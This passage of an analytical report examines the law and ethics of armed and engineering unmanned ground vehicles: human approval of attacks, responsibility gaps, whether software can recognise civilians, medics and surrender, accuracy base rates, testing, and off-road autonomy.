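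| Precautions before an attack (Article 57) | Do everything feasible to check the target, and choose weapons and tactics that spare civilians | "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" | Before launch |
| Calling off an attack (Article 57) | Stop if the target turns out not to be military, or if the harm to civilians would be excessive | Nobody | As soon as the problem becomes apparent |
| Sparing people hors de combat (Article 41) | Attack no one who is captured, surrendering or too badly hurt to fight, unless they turn hostile or try to escape | Nobody | When an attacker recognises their condition, or should recognise it |

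The phrase "those who plan or decide" plainly refers to people, and it covers junior ones. When states negotiated the protocol, Switzerland complained that the wording could burden low-ranking soldiers with decisions that belonged to their superiors. But most delegations wanted one rule for every situation, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide the fate of civilians. Both the sergeant who switches on an armed UGV and the general who approved its use therefore have legal duties.

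The protocol does not specify who must call off an attack or spare people who are out of the fight, so it can be argued that software could do both. Because these duties can arise after the commander has decided to attack, somebody or something must be able to carry them out then.

Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, so it applies to unarmed vehicles too. Jensen cites two other lawyers, Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja, who conclude that armies must design and use self-driving ground vehicles with civilians' safety in mind. A robotic bulldozer should not crush a house because its software took the wall for a bank of earth. This is a duty to build and use the machine carefully, and it doesn't require anyone to approve each movement of the blade. (Separate treaties govern vehicles that lay mines.)

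### The argument for a person near the moment of firing

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) starts from the premise that states are abstractions and can obey the law only through people. Machines can perform technical tasks, but a person must decide whether an attack is lawful and answer for that decision.

The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know who or what will trigger a strike, or exactly when, which makes it difficult to judge in advance whether the strike will be lawful. The ICRC treats each engagement as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. That person must therefore be satisfied, at activation, that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, anywhere it can fire and for as long as it stays on. They must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits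 on the targets, the area and the time.

On this reading a person does not have to approve each shot. But the ICRC doubts that anyone can make the assessment in advance when the targets are people, because their legal status depends on what they are doing and why. A civilian who steals rifles from a base to sell them is still protected from attack, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses that protection during the theft. A soldier putting down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it. (Whether better sensors and software could tell them apart is a separate, technical question.)

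The ICRC considers orders issued beforehand an insufficient precaution by themselves, because the duty to call off an unlawful attack continues after the orders are given. An army also cannot excuse itself by saying that its gun fires too fast for anyone to intervene. If it could feasibly have used a weapon that allowed a person to intervene, the law may have required it to do so.

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people and restricts the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This would exclude targets such as a bus carrying troops, which is a lawful target only while it carries them and may be civilian again by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes these limits as additions to existing law. Elsewhere the ICRC maintains that a rigorous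 legal review should already impose many of them, but it concedes that states disagree about what the present rules require. Its argument shows that using an autonomous gun against people is legally hazardous, but not that current law forbids every such use.

### The argument that a commander can decide in advance

Horowitz answers that a commander's informed decision before the attack is sufficient judgement. This fits the wording of the proportionality rule well, because the rule concerns the harm that people expect when they decide to attack, which commanders have always had to estimate beforehand.

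Jensen goes further. He thinks Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't require a human to perform it, and that software may one day perform it at least as well as a human. He would hold armies to the best possible application of the law, even if that is better than a human could manage. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, who said in 2019 that there is "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system".

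Jensen supports his view with a case devised by the researcher Merel Ekelhof. An F-16 pilot flies to bomb an enemy position, but bad weather hides it. A targeting team that includes a lawyer has already reviewed the target. The pilot relies on that review, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system, and drops the bomb without having seen the target or checked the intelligence. Attacks like this are routine, and they show that the person who releases a weapon need not be the one who judges the target.

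However, the targeting team had examined that particular position, whereas nobody has examined the person who will later walk up to an unattended gun. The pilot's case therefore supports dividing human judgement among several people much more strongly than it supports omitting judgement about the individual target.

The duty to call off an attack raises a similar problem. Far more can change while a gun is left on guard for two days than while an artillery shell is in the air for what might be a minute. Jensen cites a remark by Horowitz and Paul Scharre that people have used weapons they could not call back since someone first threw a rock in anger, but a rock lands within seconds. Jensen accepts that an autonomous weapon must be able to cancel an attack, using either outside information or its own sensors.

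A speaker at a roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) said that the duty to take precautions is continuous, usually lasting until the attack and sometimes continuing during it. He said it binds people who have both the authority and the practical ability to act. The ICRC would still hold a commander responsible for choosing a weapon that could end up beyond anyone's control, even if the commander concluded that the duty ended when jamming cut the link to the vehicle.

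### A gun left at a crossroads for two days

Suppose a commander leaves a machine-gun UGV to guard a crossroads beside an evacuated village. Its software fires at soldiers and military vehicles without human approval. On Monday morning an aerial drone finds no civilians nearby, but the gun will stay on until Wednesday morning, and the commander knows some residents may return for their belongings.

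On Tuesday a family returns in a pickup truck of the same model that enemy soldiers use. The commander could foresee this, so on the ICRC's reading, activating the gun was unlawful unless the software could reliably tell the family from soldiers. Horowitz's standard probably leads to the same result, because an officer who ignores a known danger has not made an informed decision.

The commander could try to fix the problem with tighter limits:

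- **Place.** Soldiers could block the roads and put up warning signs, much as armies already use barriers to keep civilians away from some autonomous weapons. This helps, although people who are desperate to reach their homes may go round a barrier.
- **Time.** The commander could activate the gun for two hours at a time and check the area before each period. That would take 24 separate decisions over the two days, and a unit that can make them could perhaps spare someone to watch the gun's camera.
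- **Type of target.** The gun could fire only at tanks and other armoured vehicles, which civilians don't drive. This is the safest limit legally, but a machine gun can do little to a tank. The gun is most useful against infantry, for whom advance judgement is least reliable.

None of these limits deals with soldiers who are wounded or surrender during the attack. Suppose every civilian stays away and four enemy soldiers walk up to the crossroads. All four are lawful targets, and the first burst hits two of them. One of the wounded lies unconscious, and a third soldier, unhurt, drops his rifle and raises his hands. A second burst at either man would be unlawful. The commander could not have known on Monday which soldiers would be hors de combat (out of the fight) on Tuesday, because the gun's fire changed their status.

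An operator watching through the camera, or software if it can do the job, has to notice between bursts of fire that a person has become helpless. The ICRC warns that an army using weapons that cannot recognise helpless people, particularly if it uses many such weapons, may in effect be fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which Article 40 of Additional Protocol I prohibits.

An army could often keep a person deciding when to fire, as Ukrainian soldiers did in 2025 when they defended an intersection with a remotely operated Droid. Where the remote link works, a commander would struggle to justify leaving decisions about firing on people to less capable software. Heavy jamming makes it harder to argue that the law requires a person's approval, because the law requires only feasible precautions, and feasibility depends partly on the military situation. Even then, the commander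 could use a fibre-optic cable or set the gun not to fire at people when the link is down.

Existing law therefore comes close to requiring a person's approval before this gun fires at human beings, but not before it fires at an armoured vehicle or an incoming attack drone. The requirement depends on what the commander can foresee and what the software can recognise, so it could weaken as the software improves.

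### Who answers when the machine kills the wrong person

If the army tested the gun thoroughly and the commander took every reasonable precaution, but the gun still killed the family for a reason nobody could explain, it would be hard to find someone to blame. Philosophers call this problem a responsibility gap, a term from Andreas Matthias's *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally blame a machine's maker or operator because one of them controls what it does. Matthias argued that a machine that learns may act in ways neither could predict, so neither has the control that would make blame fair.

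Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He asked whom a court should try if an autonomous weapon did something that would be a war crime for a soldier. His argument runs as follows:

1. A war can be just only if someone can justly answer for the deaths in it.
2. People can justly answer only for what they could control.
3. The designers built the machine to make its own choices, so those choices are not theirs.
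4. The officer who sent the machine did not choose its victim. Blaming the officer may mean holding someone wholly responsible for an act that he or she could not control.
5. Nobody can punish a machine, so blaming the machine achieves nothing.
6. Nobody can justly answer for the death, and it is therefore wrong to use the weapon.

*How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) treats Sparrow's version as the classic statement of the argument. The argument does not depend on the machine making more mistakes than soldiers do, so someone who accepts all six steps should reject the gun even if it kills fewer civilians than a human guard would.

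**Command responsibility** is the most common reply. Jensen finds no gap, because the people who plan or decide on an attack include commanders at every level. He also extends responsibility to those who develop, review and approve the weapon. This reply works well when the danger was foreseeable. The officer who left the gun at the crossroads, knowing that residents might return, is to blame for that decision even without controlling the individual shot.

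Holding someone responsible is harder when everyone was careful. Article 86 of the protocol makes superiors liable if they failed to act when they had reason to know that a subordinate was breaking the law. But a gun cannot commit a crime as a subordinate can, so a prosecutor would need to show that the officer's own decision was criminal. Jensen, citing the lawyer Laura Dickinson, notes that most war crimes require intent, which may be missing. Dickinson recommends relying more on administrative measures, such as inquiries, disciplinary sanctions and changes in procedure.

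An officer could also agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the machine does. This would be fairer than choosing someone to blame afterwards, and it would give senior officers a strong reason to demand good tests. But the officer still wouldn't control the shot, so this answers Sparrow's objection only if consent can replace control.

State responsibility covers more cases because it doesn't depend on finding a guilty individual. Under Article 91, a warring party is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and it must pay compensation for breaches if the case demands it. The family's surviving relatives could have a claim against the state that fielded the gun. Compensation would not satisfy someone who thinks a person should stand trial for a wrongful killing, but having to pay it gives the state a reason to withdraw a faulty weapon.

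**Other weapons leave similar gaps in responsibility**, according to a further reply. A shell with a hidden defect can land on a house even if the gunners did everything right. Ramos took responsibility when his Rangers fired on their own side, but an honest human mistake that kills or injures someone isn't necessarily a crime. In Galliott and Forge, Galliott argues that the alleged gap is an inadequate reason for a ban and that writers often stretch the conditions for responsibility too far.

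*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) argues that it is incoherent to describe a weapon as making genuine decisions while bearing no responsibility for them. If the weapon doesn't really decide anything, then it is a complicated tool, and the people who made and used it made the relevant decisions. This objection seriously weakens the third step of Sparrow's argument. It weakens Matthias's argument less, because that argument requires only that a machine's makers and users cannot predict its behavior, whether or not it makes real decisions.

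The remaining responsibility gap is much smaller than the one Sparrow describes. It consists of serious errors that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, made by weapons that people tested and used with care. There may be few real cases to examine. Experts cited by Al-Monitor (2026) in August knew of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons directly against people, although Castellanos-Jankiewicz has reported that such weapons killed people in Ukraine.

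The gap is also a weak argument for requiring approval of each attack. An operator with only seconds to approve a target can be named in the report as responsible, but may have had little more control than the commander. This is another example of Elish's moral crumple zone. Approval closes the gap only if the operator has enough time and information to refuse for good reasons. An army might do better to decide who is responsible for a gun before anyone switches it on, as Deveraux recommends.

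### Whether a machine could obey the law better

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that autonomous weapons could eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do. *Autonomous Weapon Systems for the Land Domain*, Milani's paper on ground weapons for the Australian Army, summarises Arkin's reasoning. A robot has no instinct to survive, so it cannot shoot too soon out of fear for its life. It has no desire for revenge after a friend's death, and combat stress doesn't impair how it takes in new information.

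A frightened sentry at the crossroads might shoot at the pickup because he could be killed if he waited another ten seconds. The army can take the risk of letting a UGV wait. It could even prohibit firing the UGV's gun at people until someone fires at the vehicle, and accept losing some vehicles as a result.

But much of this benefit comes from taking the soldier out of the vehicle, and the soldier can still decide whether to fire. A remote operator in a cellar is much safer than a sentry at the crossroads and can wait before firing. The operator may still be angry, exhausted or worried about nearby comrades, so Arkin's argument still has some force. It supports autonomous fire over remote operation only to the extent that these pressures cause more unlawful shots than the software would.

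Milani, who wants Australia to develop these weapons, also gives reasons the software might do worse. A system trained on one set of examples can respond inappropriately to a situation those examples didn't cover, whereas a soldier who has never seen a family push a piano down a road will probably still recognise a family. Soldiers also sometimes hold their fire out of pity when the law would allow them to shoot, which a machine that follows the law exactly would not do. Arkin himself acknowledges the concern that governments might go to war more readily if they could send robots instead of citizens.

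Arkin's argument is a prediction about performance, and armies could test it. They would need to compare the machine with trained people, including remote operators, in the same situations, and count both the civilians each hit and the surrenders each missed.

### The dignity objection

The ICRC has moral as well as legal objections, though it keeps the moral ones out of its legal analysis. It argues that delegating life-and-death decisions to machines diminishes the moral agency of the people who use the weapon and the human dignity of the people it attacks. When the gun at the crossroads kills a soldier, its software has matched him to a pattern, and no person has considered whether he in particular should die. On this view he has been wronged even if he was a lawful target and a human sniper would have shot him at the same moment.

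An obvious objection to the dignity argument is that people in war are already killed without anyone considering them individually. Artillery crews do this when they shell a trench, and the soldiers in it may die more slowly and painfully than they would from an autonomous gun's bullets. If the shelling respects their dignity, it isn't clear why the gun does not. Heller's criticism of comparing machines with an idealised human soldier also applies, since few soldiers in a firefight reflect on the lives of the people they shoot.

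Defenders can answer that the artillery crew at least decided to attack that trench on that day, while the commander at the crossroads left open whether anyone would die. That difference is real, but it is one of degree, because a commander who activates the gun for ten minutes as an enemy patrol approaches has chosen those men about as specifically as the artillery crew chose the men in the trench.

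The moral objection to an attack that no person approved depends largely on whether the machine or the commander does the killing. If the machine does, the objection is that something incapable of understanding death has taken a life. If the gun is only the commander's tool, the objection is that the commander showed too little concern for the victims, which could be true with many weapons.

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) concedes that the case for letting machines select targets in restricted settings is stronger than critics acknowledge. He still defends the intuition that using such weapons is ethically problematic because it fails to respect the enemy's humanity.

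The dignity objection is the most direct argument for requiring a person to approve each attack on a human being. But approving an attack with a hurried click shows the victim little respect, so supporters of the objection have reason to want approval to be slow and informed.

### If the machine were perfectly accurate

If a gun could recognise every civilian, surrender and disabling wound, and never fired at anyone or anything the law protects, most of the legal case for human approval would disappear. A commander could leave it at a crossroads for two days, confident that it would not fire at a family and would stop firing at a soldier who raised his hands.

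Judging proportionality would take more than accurate recognition. If an enemy armoured vehicle stopped beside the family's house, the gun could identify both perfectly and still have to weigh the danger to the family against the military value of attacking the vehicle. The ICRC thinks such assessments involve values and cannot be reduced to a formula. Jensen expects that software might learn to make them. Until it can, the commander could avoid the problem by not allowing the gun to fire near houses.

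A machine that never made mistakes would also close the responsibility gap, because there would be no wrongful deaths to answer for. A nearly perfect machine would save many lives but could widen the gap, because nobody would be to blame for a larger share of its errors. An officer who uses a gun near civilians is reckless if the gun makes frequent mistakes. If it makes one mistake in a million engagements, the officer, the designers and the testers may all have acted reasonably, and there may be nobody to blame when it kills a child.

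Greater accuracy would not resolve the dignity objection, which does not depend on weapons making mistakes. It also would not resolve the worry that leaders would start wars more easily, or the ICRC's concern that police forces, armed groups or terrorists would acquire weapons designed to target people. It might make that last danger worse, because a weapon that can reliably identify soldiers could probably be trained to identify protesters.

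## Whether a machine can tell who may be attacked

The legal case for human approval weakens as software gets better at recognising people the law protects. Software can already find a tank or a person in a camera image. It is much less clear that software can tell a soldier from a medic, or notice that someone who was just fighting is now surrendering. There are few public measurements of how well armed UGVs perform these tasks.

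### From a camera image to a target

An armed UGV often carries a daylight camera and a thermal camera, which makes a picture from heat instead of light. Recognition software typically works through the pictures in four steps:

1. **Detection.** The software searches the image for areas that resemble the examples in its training, and draws a box round each one.
2. **Class label.** It assigns each box to a category, such as "person", "truck" or "tank". The designers choose the categories in advance, so a system with no category for medics will label a medic as something else.
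3. **Confidence score.** It gives each label a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how well the image matches. A score of 0.9 does not guarantee that the label is right nine times out of ten, especially in conditions that the training examples didn't cover. The army sets a threshold below which the software ignores a box. A low threshold produces more false alarms, and a high one produces more missed targets.
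4. **Track.** It links the boxes in successive frames, so that it can follow one moving person. If two people walk behind a wall and one comes out, the software may attach the track to the wrong one. An operator who had approved an attack on the first man could then hit the second.

Distance limits all of these steps. Suppose an image is 1,080 pixels high and covers 60 metres vertically at a range of 300 metres. A standing man is about 31 pixels tall in it, and his 90 cm rifle is about 16 pixels long. At 900 metres the man is about 10 pixels tall and the rifle is about 5 pixels long, probably too few to tell it from a spade. A longer lens would enlarge both but show a narrower stretch of ground.

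A thermal camera can pick out a warm body in the dark, but it doesn't show colour, so much of the difference between a uniform and a farmer's jacket is lost. On a hot afternoon the ground can be about as warm as a person, which may make people hard to see at all.

### Why the ground is harder than the air or the sea

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks software can recognise some military targets well. His *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) points out that every ship has its own acoustic profile, and that a weapon hunting submarines is very unlikely to meet a civilian one. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article defending autonomous weapons, adds that military aircraft fly much faster than airliners and carry electronic tags that identify them to their own side. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), from the Dutch peace organisation PAX, notes that older defensive guns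 fire at fixed types of target, such as projectiles in the sky, so the operator is more likely to understand what might set them off.

A UGV's camera is close to the ground, where a hedge or a parked car can hide most of a person. The software may have to identify someone from only a helmet and one shoulder. Ramos also lists rubble, burned-out vehicles, civilians who move unpredictably and enemies who try to blend in as difficulties.

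Enemies can also try to fool the software. A net that breaks up the outline of a gun can hide it from the software. An inflatable tank with a heater inside may look real on a thermal camera, and firing at it wastes ammunition and reveals where the shots came from. These tricks don't necessarily endanger civilians, but fighters who dress as civilians do, because an army that loosens its criteria to catch them will also hit more real civilians.

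### Recognising an object and judging a status

A tank is a lawful target because of what it is, and designers can train software to recognise its shape and heat. The software can still make mistakes, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that attacks civilian construction machinery. Military engineering vehicles make this problem worse because some, including Israel's Robdozer, are armoured versions of commercial bulldozers.

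Whether a person may be attacked depends partly on what that person is doing, and the answer can change in seconds.

| Who or what is in view | What software could look for | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | Shape, size, engine heat | A decoy or a large digger matches |
| Uniformed soldier | Uniform, helmet, rifle | The soldier is a medic or a chaplain |
| Fighter without a uniform | A weapon aimed or fired | A lookout with a phone doesn't match, and a civilian defending his house does |
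| Medic | A red cross or similar emblem | Mud, darkness or distance hides the emblem |
| Soldier giving up | Raised hands, a white cloth, a rifle on the ground | The soldier has a broken arm and raises only one hand |
| Soldier too badly hurt to fight | A body lying still, with no weapon in hand | A soldier taking careful aim also lies still |

Sparrow suggests that a machine could find enemy soldiers by treating every heat source the size of a human body as a soldier if it is within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. The rule is easy to program and might work well on troops advancing across a field, but it would also pick out a man who had just laid his rifle at his feet.

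*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* is more optimistic. It argues that machines can already recognise uniforms, which would settle most cases in a war between regular armies. Against fighters who wear no uniform, it recommends holding fire until someone does something violent, as human soldiers often have to do. The software would then have to determine only whether a person is armed and where the weapon is pointing. It would treat people who carry supplies, lay bombs or direct mortar fire by phone as civilians until it had conclusive evidence that they were taking part.

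That rule would protect many civilians. But the gun would not fire at the man on the phone, even while the mortars he was directing hit the troops behind it. A commander under pressure would be tempted to add a target category that covers him, and software that treats people with phones as targets would be very dangerous in a village.

### Recognising surrender

Sparrow assumed for the sake of argument that a machine can tell military objects from civilian ones, and asked whether it could also recognise surrender. He saw no reason in principle why it couldn't, but expected the task to remain difficult for perhaps several decades.

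Part of the difficulty is visual, because it is harder to notice that soldiers have dropped their weapons, left cover and put their hands up than to notice that they are soldiers. Sparrow also wrote eleven years ago that no vision system could reliably recognise objects in real time while moving through varied surroundings in natural light. Software that estimates a person's posture from video has since become common.

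Sparrow's argument about context has held up better. Signals for surrender differ between countries and types of unit, and two armies may not share them. He concludes that recognising surrender means recognising intentions. Soldiers who surrender intend to stop fighting and put themselves under the enemy's control. They also intend the enemy to notice this, and the signal to be so plain that missing it would be negligent or unreasonable.

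Soldiers can also fake a surrender, which the laws of war prohibit. If a gun always held its fire when it detected raised hands, enemy troops could raise their hands whenever it had a clear shot and pick up their rifles once it had moved on. If the gun ignored raised hands after one such trick, it might kill the next soldier who was really surrendering. The gun probably couldn't take prisoners. Sparrow thinks that soldiers who surrendered to a machine, with no troops nearby to collect them, would be entitled to rejoin the fight after a reasonable time. Armies that knew this might suspect every surrender to a machine.

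*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* counters that recognising surrender does not require inferring what a soldier privately intends. The law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so the soldier is responsible for making it clear. According to the article, machines can reliably recognise visible patterns of movement such as laying down a weapon and raising both hands, and some autonomous platforms already do.

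This is a good answer to the point about intentions, since human soldiers also have to rely on outward signs. It is less convincing about reliability, because a system might recognise raised hands on a clear day but miss them in smoke, from behind, or when the person surrendering is still holding a rifle overhead.

A wounded soldier may be unable to give any signal. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* compares soldiers clearing a trench, who can hear screams and look at a person before firing, with a pilot overhead, who can't. It argues that the soldiers should take more care because they can find out more. By that reasoning, armies should expect a UGV that has good cameras and fires from 100 metres to do much better than the pilot.

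Robots have begun to assess injuries, though to help people rather than to decide whether to attack them. In autumn 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held a competition in the US state of Georgia in which aerial drones and UGVs searched for casualties after a simulated plane crash and a simulated night ambush. The winning team's robots detected vital signs and patterns of injury despite smoke and darkness. If they mistook a healthy person for a casualty, they would lose a little time, whereas an armed UGV that mistook a healthy enemy for a casualty might be destroyed. Its designers would therefore be under pressure to make it slow to conclude that anyone was out of the fight.

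Sparrow considers several ways round the problem and doubts that any would entirely succeed:

- **Asking a person's permission.** This works only if the machine asks before every attack. A gun that asks only when it detects a possible surrender will never ask about the surrenders it fails to detect. But a gun that always asks can't fire when its link is down or when events move too fast for its operator.
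- **Firing only at unmanned machines, or at people who are shooting.** Enemy soldiers would soon learn to stop shooting when the gun was in range, and they would be entitled to do so. Sparrow thinks this would rule out many military uses. It might still suit a UGV guarding a road, because enemies who dare not shoot have trouble taking the road.
- **Limiting how long the weapon acts alone.** Sparrow is less worried about a weapon that reaches its target soon after launch, since the people there have little time to surrender. A UGV left on guard overnight gives them hours, so its inability to recognise surrender matters much more.

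### Soldiers who surrendered to robots

In January 2026 three Russian soldiers near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine, surrendered to a Ukrainian UGV. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes this as probably the first recorded surrender to a remotely piloted ground vehicle. Since the vehicle had a pilot, a person watching the video presumably judged that the men were surrendering. The incident shows that soldiers will surrender to a machine when they believe someone is watching through it, but it does not show that software could have made the same judgement.

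Later in 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that ground robots and aerial drones had taken an enemy position without infantry, and that the Russians there had surrendered. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* found that the closest match was an assault north of Kharkiv in December 2025 by the Khartiya Brigade of the National Guard, which used 50 aerial drones and an unspecified number of UGVs. But the Wall Street Journal, which watched footage of the assault, reported no surrenders, and a brigade spokesperson said that troops who later entered the position found Russian corpses. Zelenskyy may have meant another operation, but if he meant this one, one of the two accounts is incomplete.

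Soldiers have been surrendering to flying drones since 2022. Ukraine's "I Want to Live" programme let a Russian soldier text ahead to arrange a time, wait for a drone and follow it out with his hands up. The Ukrainian defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that more than 100 Russian soldiers surrendered over one winter thanks to unmanned systems.

An appointment to surrender makes recognition much easier, because the operator already knows that someone at that place and time wants to give up. Sparrow discusses a similar idea, in which all military units would carry "surrender beacons". If a soldier decides to surrender only when an armed UGV comes round the corner, an appointment can't help him, and a beacon helps only if he is carrying one that works.

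### What armies field and test now

Recognition software on Ukrainian armed UGVs helps operators find people. According to the Lowy Institute, DevDroid has added a system to its vehicles that uses several cameras, including thermal ones, to help operators detect enemy soldiers and movement at longer range. The software doesn't need to reliably identify lawful targets for this job, because a false detection, such as a cow, takes only a couple of seconds of the operator's time.

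People still made every firing decision on Ukraine's armed UGVs in March 2026, according to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site that relayed a BBC report. DroneXL attributes this to ethics and law rather than to limits in the technology. But an officer of the 33rd Mechanised Brigade gave a more technical reason: "Robots can misidentify the wrong person or attack a civilian." If that is his main concern, better software could change his mind.

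DevDroid is planning for vehicles that do more without human control. Its chief executive, Yuriy Poritsky, has described a UGV that would drive to a chosen place, fire on enemy soldiers if they advanced, and return after a set time. Such a vehicle would be similar to the gun left at a crossroads, and it would need to recognise whether soldiers were surrendering or wounded, as well as whether they were moving.

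The American programme has automated more of the search. On 15 October 2026 DARPA sent four driverless vehicles to look for targets on a range at Fort Knox, Kentucky. One vehicle climbed a hill while the others waited, and stopped halfway up when it spotted a potential target (Campbell and Slayton, 2026, *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets*). Two more vehicles moved forward in support, and a simulated rocket strike hit a target about 300 yards (270 metres) away. The US military's European Command had asked for the demonstration to learn whether such vehicles could find enemy forces ahead of its troops.

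Jason Gregory of DARPA said the vehicles move and detect targets by themselves but don't fire until a person tells them to, according to a Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, which draws on DARPA's post about the experiment, quotes the rule that a human operator "has to approve any type of engagement".

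The experiment is good evidence that several vehicles can search rough ground together and report what they find, but weak evidence that they can tell who may be attacked. Satellite images had already suggested where to look, which made the task easier than watching a road that anyone might use. The press accounts don't mention anyone on the range playing civilians, medics or surrendering soldiers. They also don't report how many targets the vehicles missed or how often they stopped for something harmless. DARPA planned further tests for December 2026 to get soldiers' opinions of the vehicles.

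### Why 95% accuracy is not enough

An accuracy figure can be misleading when most of the people in view are not fighters. Suppose that 1,000 people pass an armed UGV, and 100 of them are enemy fighters. The software has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95 of every 100 fighters, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it ignores 95 of every 100 other people.

The software flags 95 fighters and misses 5. It also flags 45 of the 900 others, or 5%. So about a third of the 140 people it flags are not fighters.

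The share of mistakes depends heavily on how many fighters there are, even if the software stays the same:

| Fighters among 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who are not fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 72% |

A system that does well on an exercise range, where half the figures are targets, could therefore do very badly near a village. In a crowd with 100 fighters per 1,000 people, its specificity would have to be about 99.9% to keep non-fighters to about 1% of the people it flags.

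Raising the threshold reduces the share of flagged people who are not fighters, but it also makes the software miss more fighters. If the army accepted a sensitivity of 70% in exchange for a specificity of 99.5%, the software would flag 70 fighters and four or five other people, so about 6% of those flagged would not be fighters. It would miss the other 30 fighters. An army might accept that for a UGV guarding an empty road, but probably not for one protecting a platoon.

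The problem gets worse over time. If a resident walks past the gun once a day, and each pass carries an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the software has a 40% chance of flagging that resident at least once in ten days. But the errors may not be independent. A woman whose crutch resembles a rifle might set off the alarm every time she passes, both at this gun and at every other gun running the same software.

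If a gun fired by itself, 45 false alarms would mean 45 people shot by mistake, but they are only a nuisance in an aid that highlights people for an operator, provided that the operator checks them properly and doesn't simply trust the box on the screen.

### Comparing the machine with a soldier

Soldiers also make these mistakes, as Ramos did, and Sparrow acknowledges that people often fail to recognise surrender in war. Trabucco's *Beyond the Ban* compares how well autonomous weapons and human soldiers can follow the law. But human specificity is hard to measure and compare with the machine's, because investigators may learn of a civilian whom a sentry shot, while nobody records the hundreds of people he looked at and rightly left alone.

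What the army would use instead also matters. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* describes a hypothetical enemy command centre in a city, where five to ten of the staff are civilians. A bomb would kill everyone inside. An armed autonomous drone would recognise the soldiers by their uniforms, but it would also be expected to kill three to five civilians because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The article concludes that the attacker should choose the drone, even knowing that it will target some civilians by mistake.

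On those numbers, the drone is clearly better than the bomb. But the usual alternative to an armed UGV that fires by itself is the same UGV with a soldier watching its camera. That soldier could probably tell a cleaner from a rifleman at close range. The comparison with a bomb is relevant when the link is down and the only other way to stop an attack is to shell the area.

### A test that would settle the matter

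An army could learn much more by testing the software alone, a remote operator alone, and an operator using the software on the same scenes. Actors would play soldiers, medics, wounded men and civilians with tools. Most would play civilians, since most people near a village would be civilians. Some actors would surrender in different ways, and a few would feign surrender. A separate team would study the software and then prepare camouflage and decoys. Some scenes would use uniforms, weather and terrain that the software's designers had never seen.

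The testers would fix the threshold beforehand so that nobody could adjust it to suit the results. They would also report errors for each group separately, because a single accuracy figure could hide that the software recognised nearly every rifle but missed half the surrenders.

Testers would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that a gun wrongly targets fewer than one protected person in 1,000. A demonstration with one target on a hillside is far too small. Simulation could supply more encounters, but only if the testers had checked that the software made the same mistakes in simulation as it did outdoors.

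The army would still have to decide what counts as passing. Sparrow sets out three standards for recognising surrender: matching what soldiers do in combat, matching what they would do if they made every reasonable effort, or coming close to perfection. He thinks people who judge weapons by the harm they prevent should accept a machine that meets the lowest standard, while those who think each surrendering soldier has a right to protection should insist on at least the middle one. He leaves open which is correct.

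The middle standard seems the most suitable for an armed UGV with a working link, because the army could use a careful remote operator instead. A trial could measure that operator's performance directly. After any substantial software change, the army would have to repeat at least part of the trial, since an update that made the software better at recognizing rifles could make it worse at recognizing raised hands.

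## Whether the vehicles can cross a battlefield without an operator

Even if a person makes every firing decision, an armed UGV still has to reach the place where it will fire, and an engineering vehicle has to reach the minefield. One soldier might look after several vehicles if software can drive them there, but if the software often gets stuck, someone has to watch each vehicle or stay ready to take over.

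The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) found no evidence that the software of the time could support a tactically significant cross-country drive in combat. Driverless vehicles have since covered hundreds of kilometres of desert and scrub in RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency), a DARPA programme that began in 2021 and was close to its end in January 2026. Figures for how often a person had to help them are much harder to find.

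### How a vehicle drives itself off-road

The software combines camera and lidar readings into a map of the vehicle's surroundings. Cameras record colour and texture, while lidar measures distance and shape by timing the reflections of laser pulses. In *TravSUITE*, Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) used a map 100 metres square, centred on the vehicle and divided into cells 40 cm across.

The software then estimates where the vehicle can pass by giving each cell a penalty, which is high for a boulder and low for a firm trail. Triest and colleagues' system also gives each cell a maximum speed.

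Often, a long-range planner picks a series of waypoints leading to the goal, and a short-range planner compares many possible paths over the next few seconds and chooses the one with the lowest total cost. Control software then turns the chosen path into steering, throttle and braking. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) describes tests of this two-planner arrangement on a research UGV at up to 2 m/s (7 km/h).

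All of this depends on an accurate position. A satellite receiver provides one until an enemy jams the signal. The software can then estimate the position by adding up the vehicle's movements. It measures these with inertial sensors, which detect acceleration and turning, and by comparing each lidar scan or camera image with the last. Small errors accumulate, and an error of 1% of the distance travelled would put the vehicle 150 metres off after 15 km, which could take it into a nearby minefield. Matching hills and other landmarks against a map can correct some of the drift.

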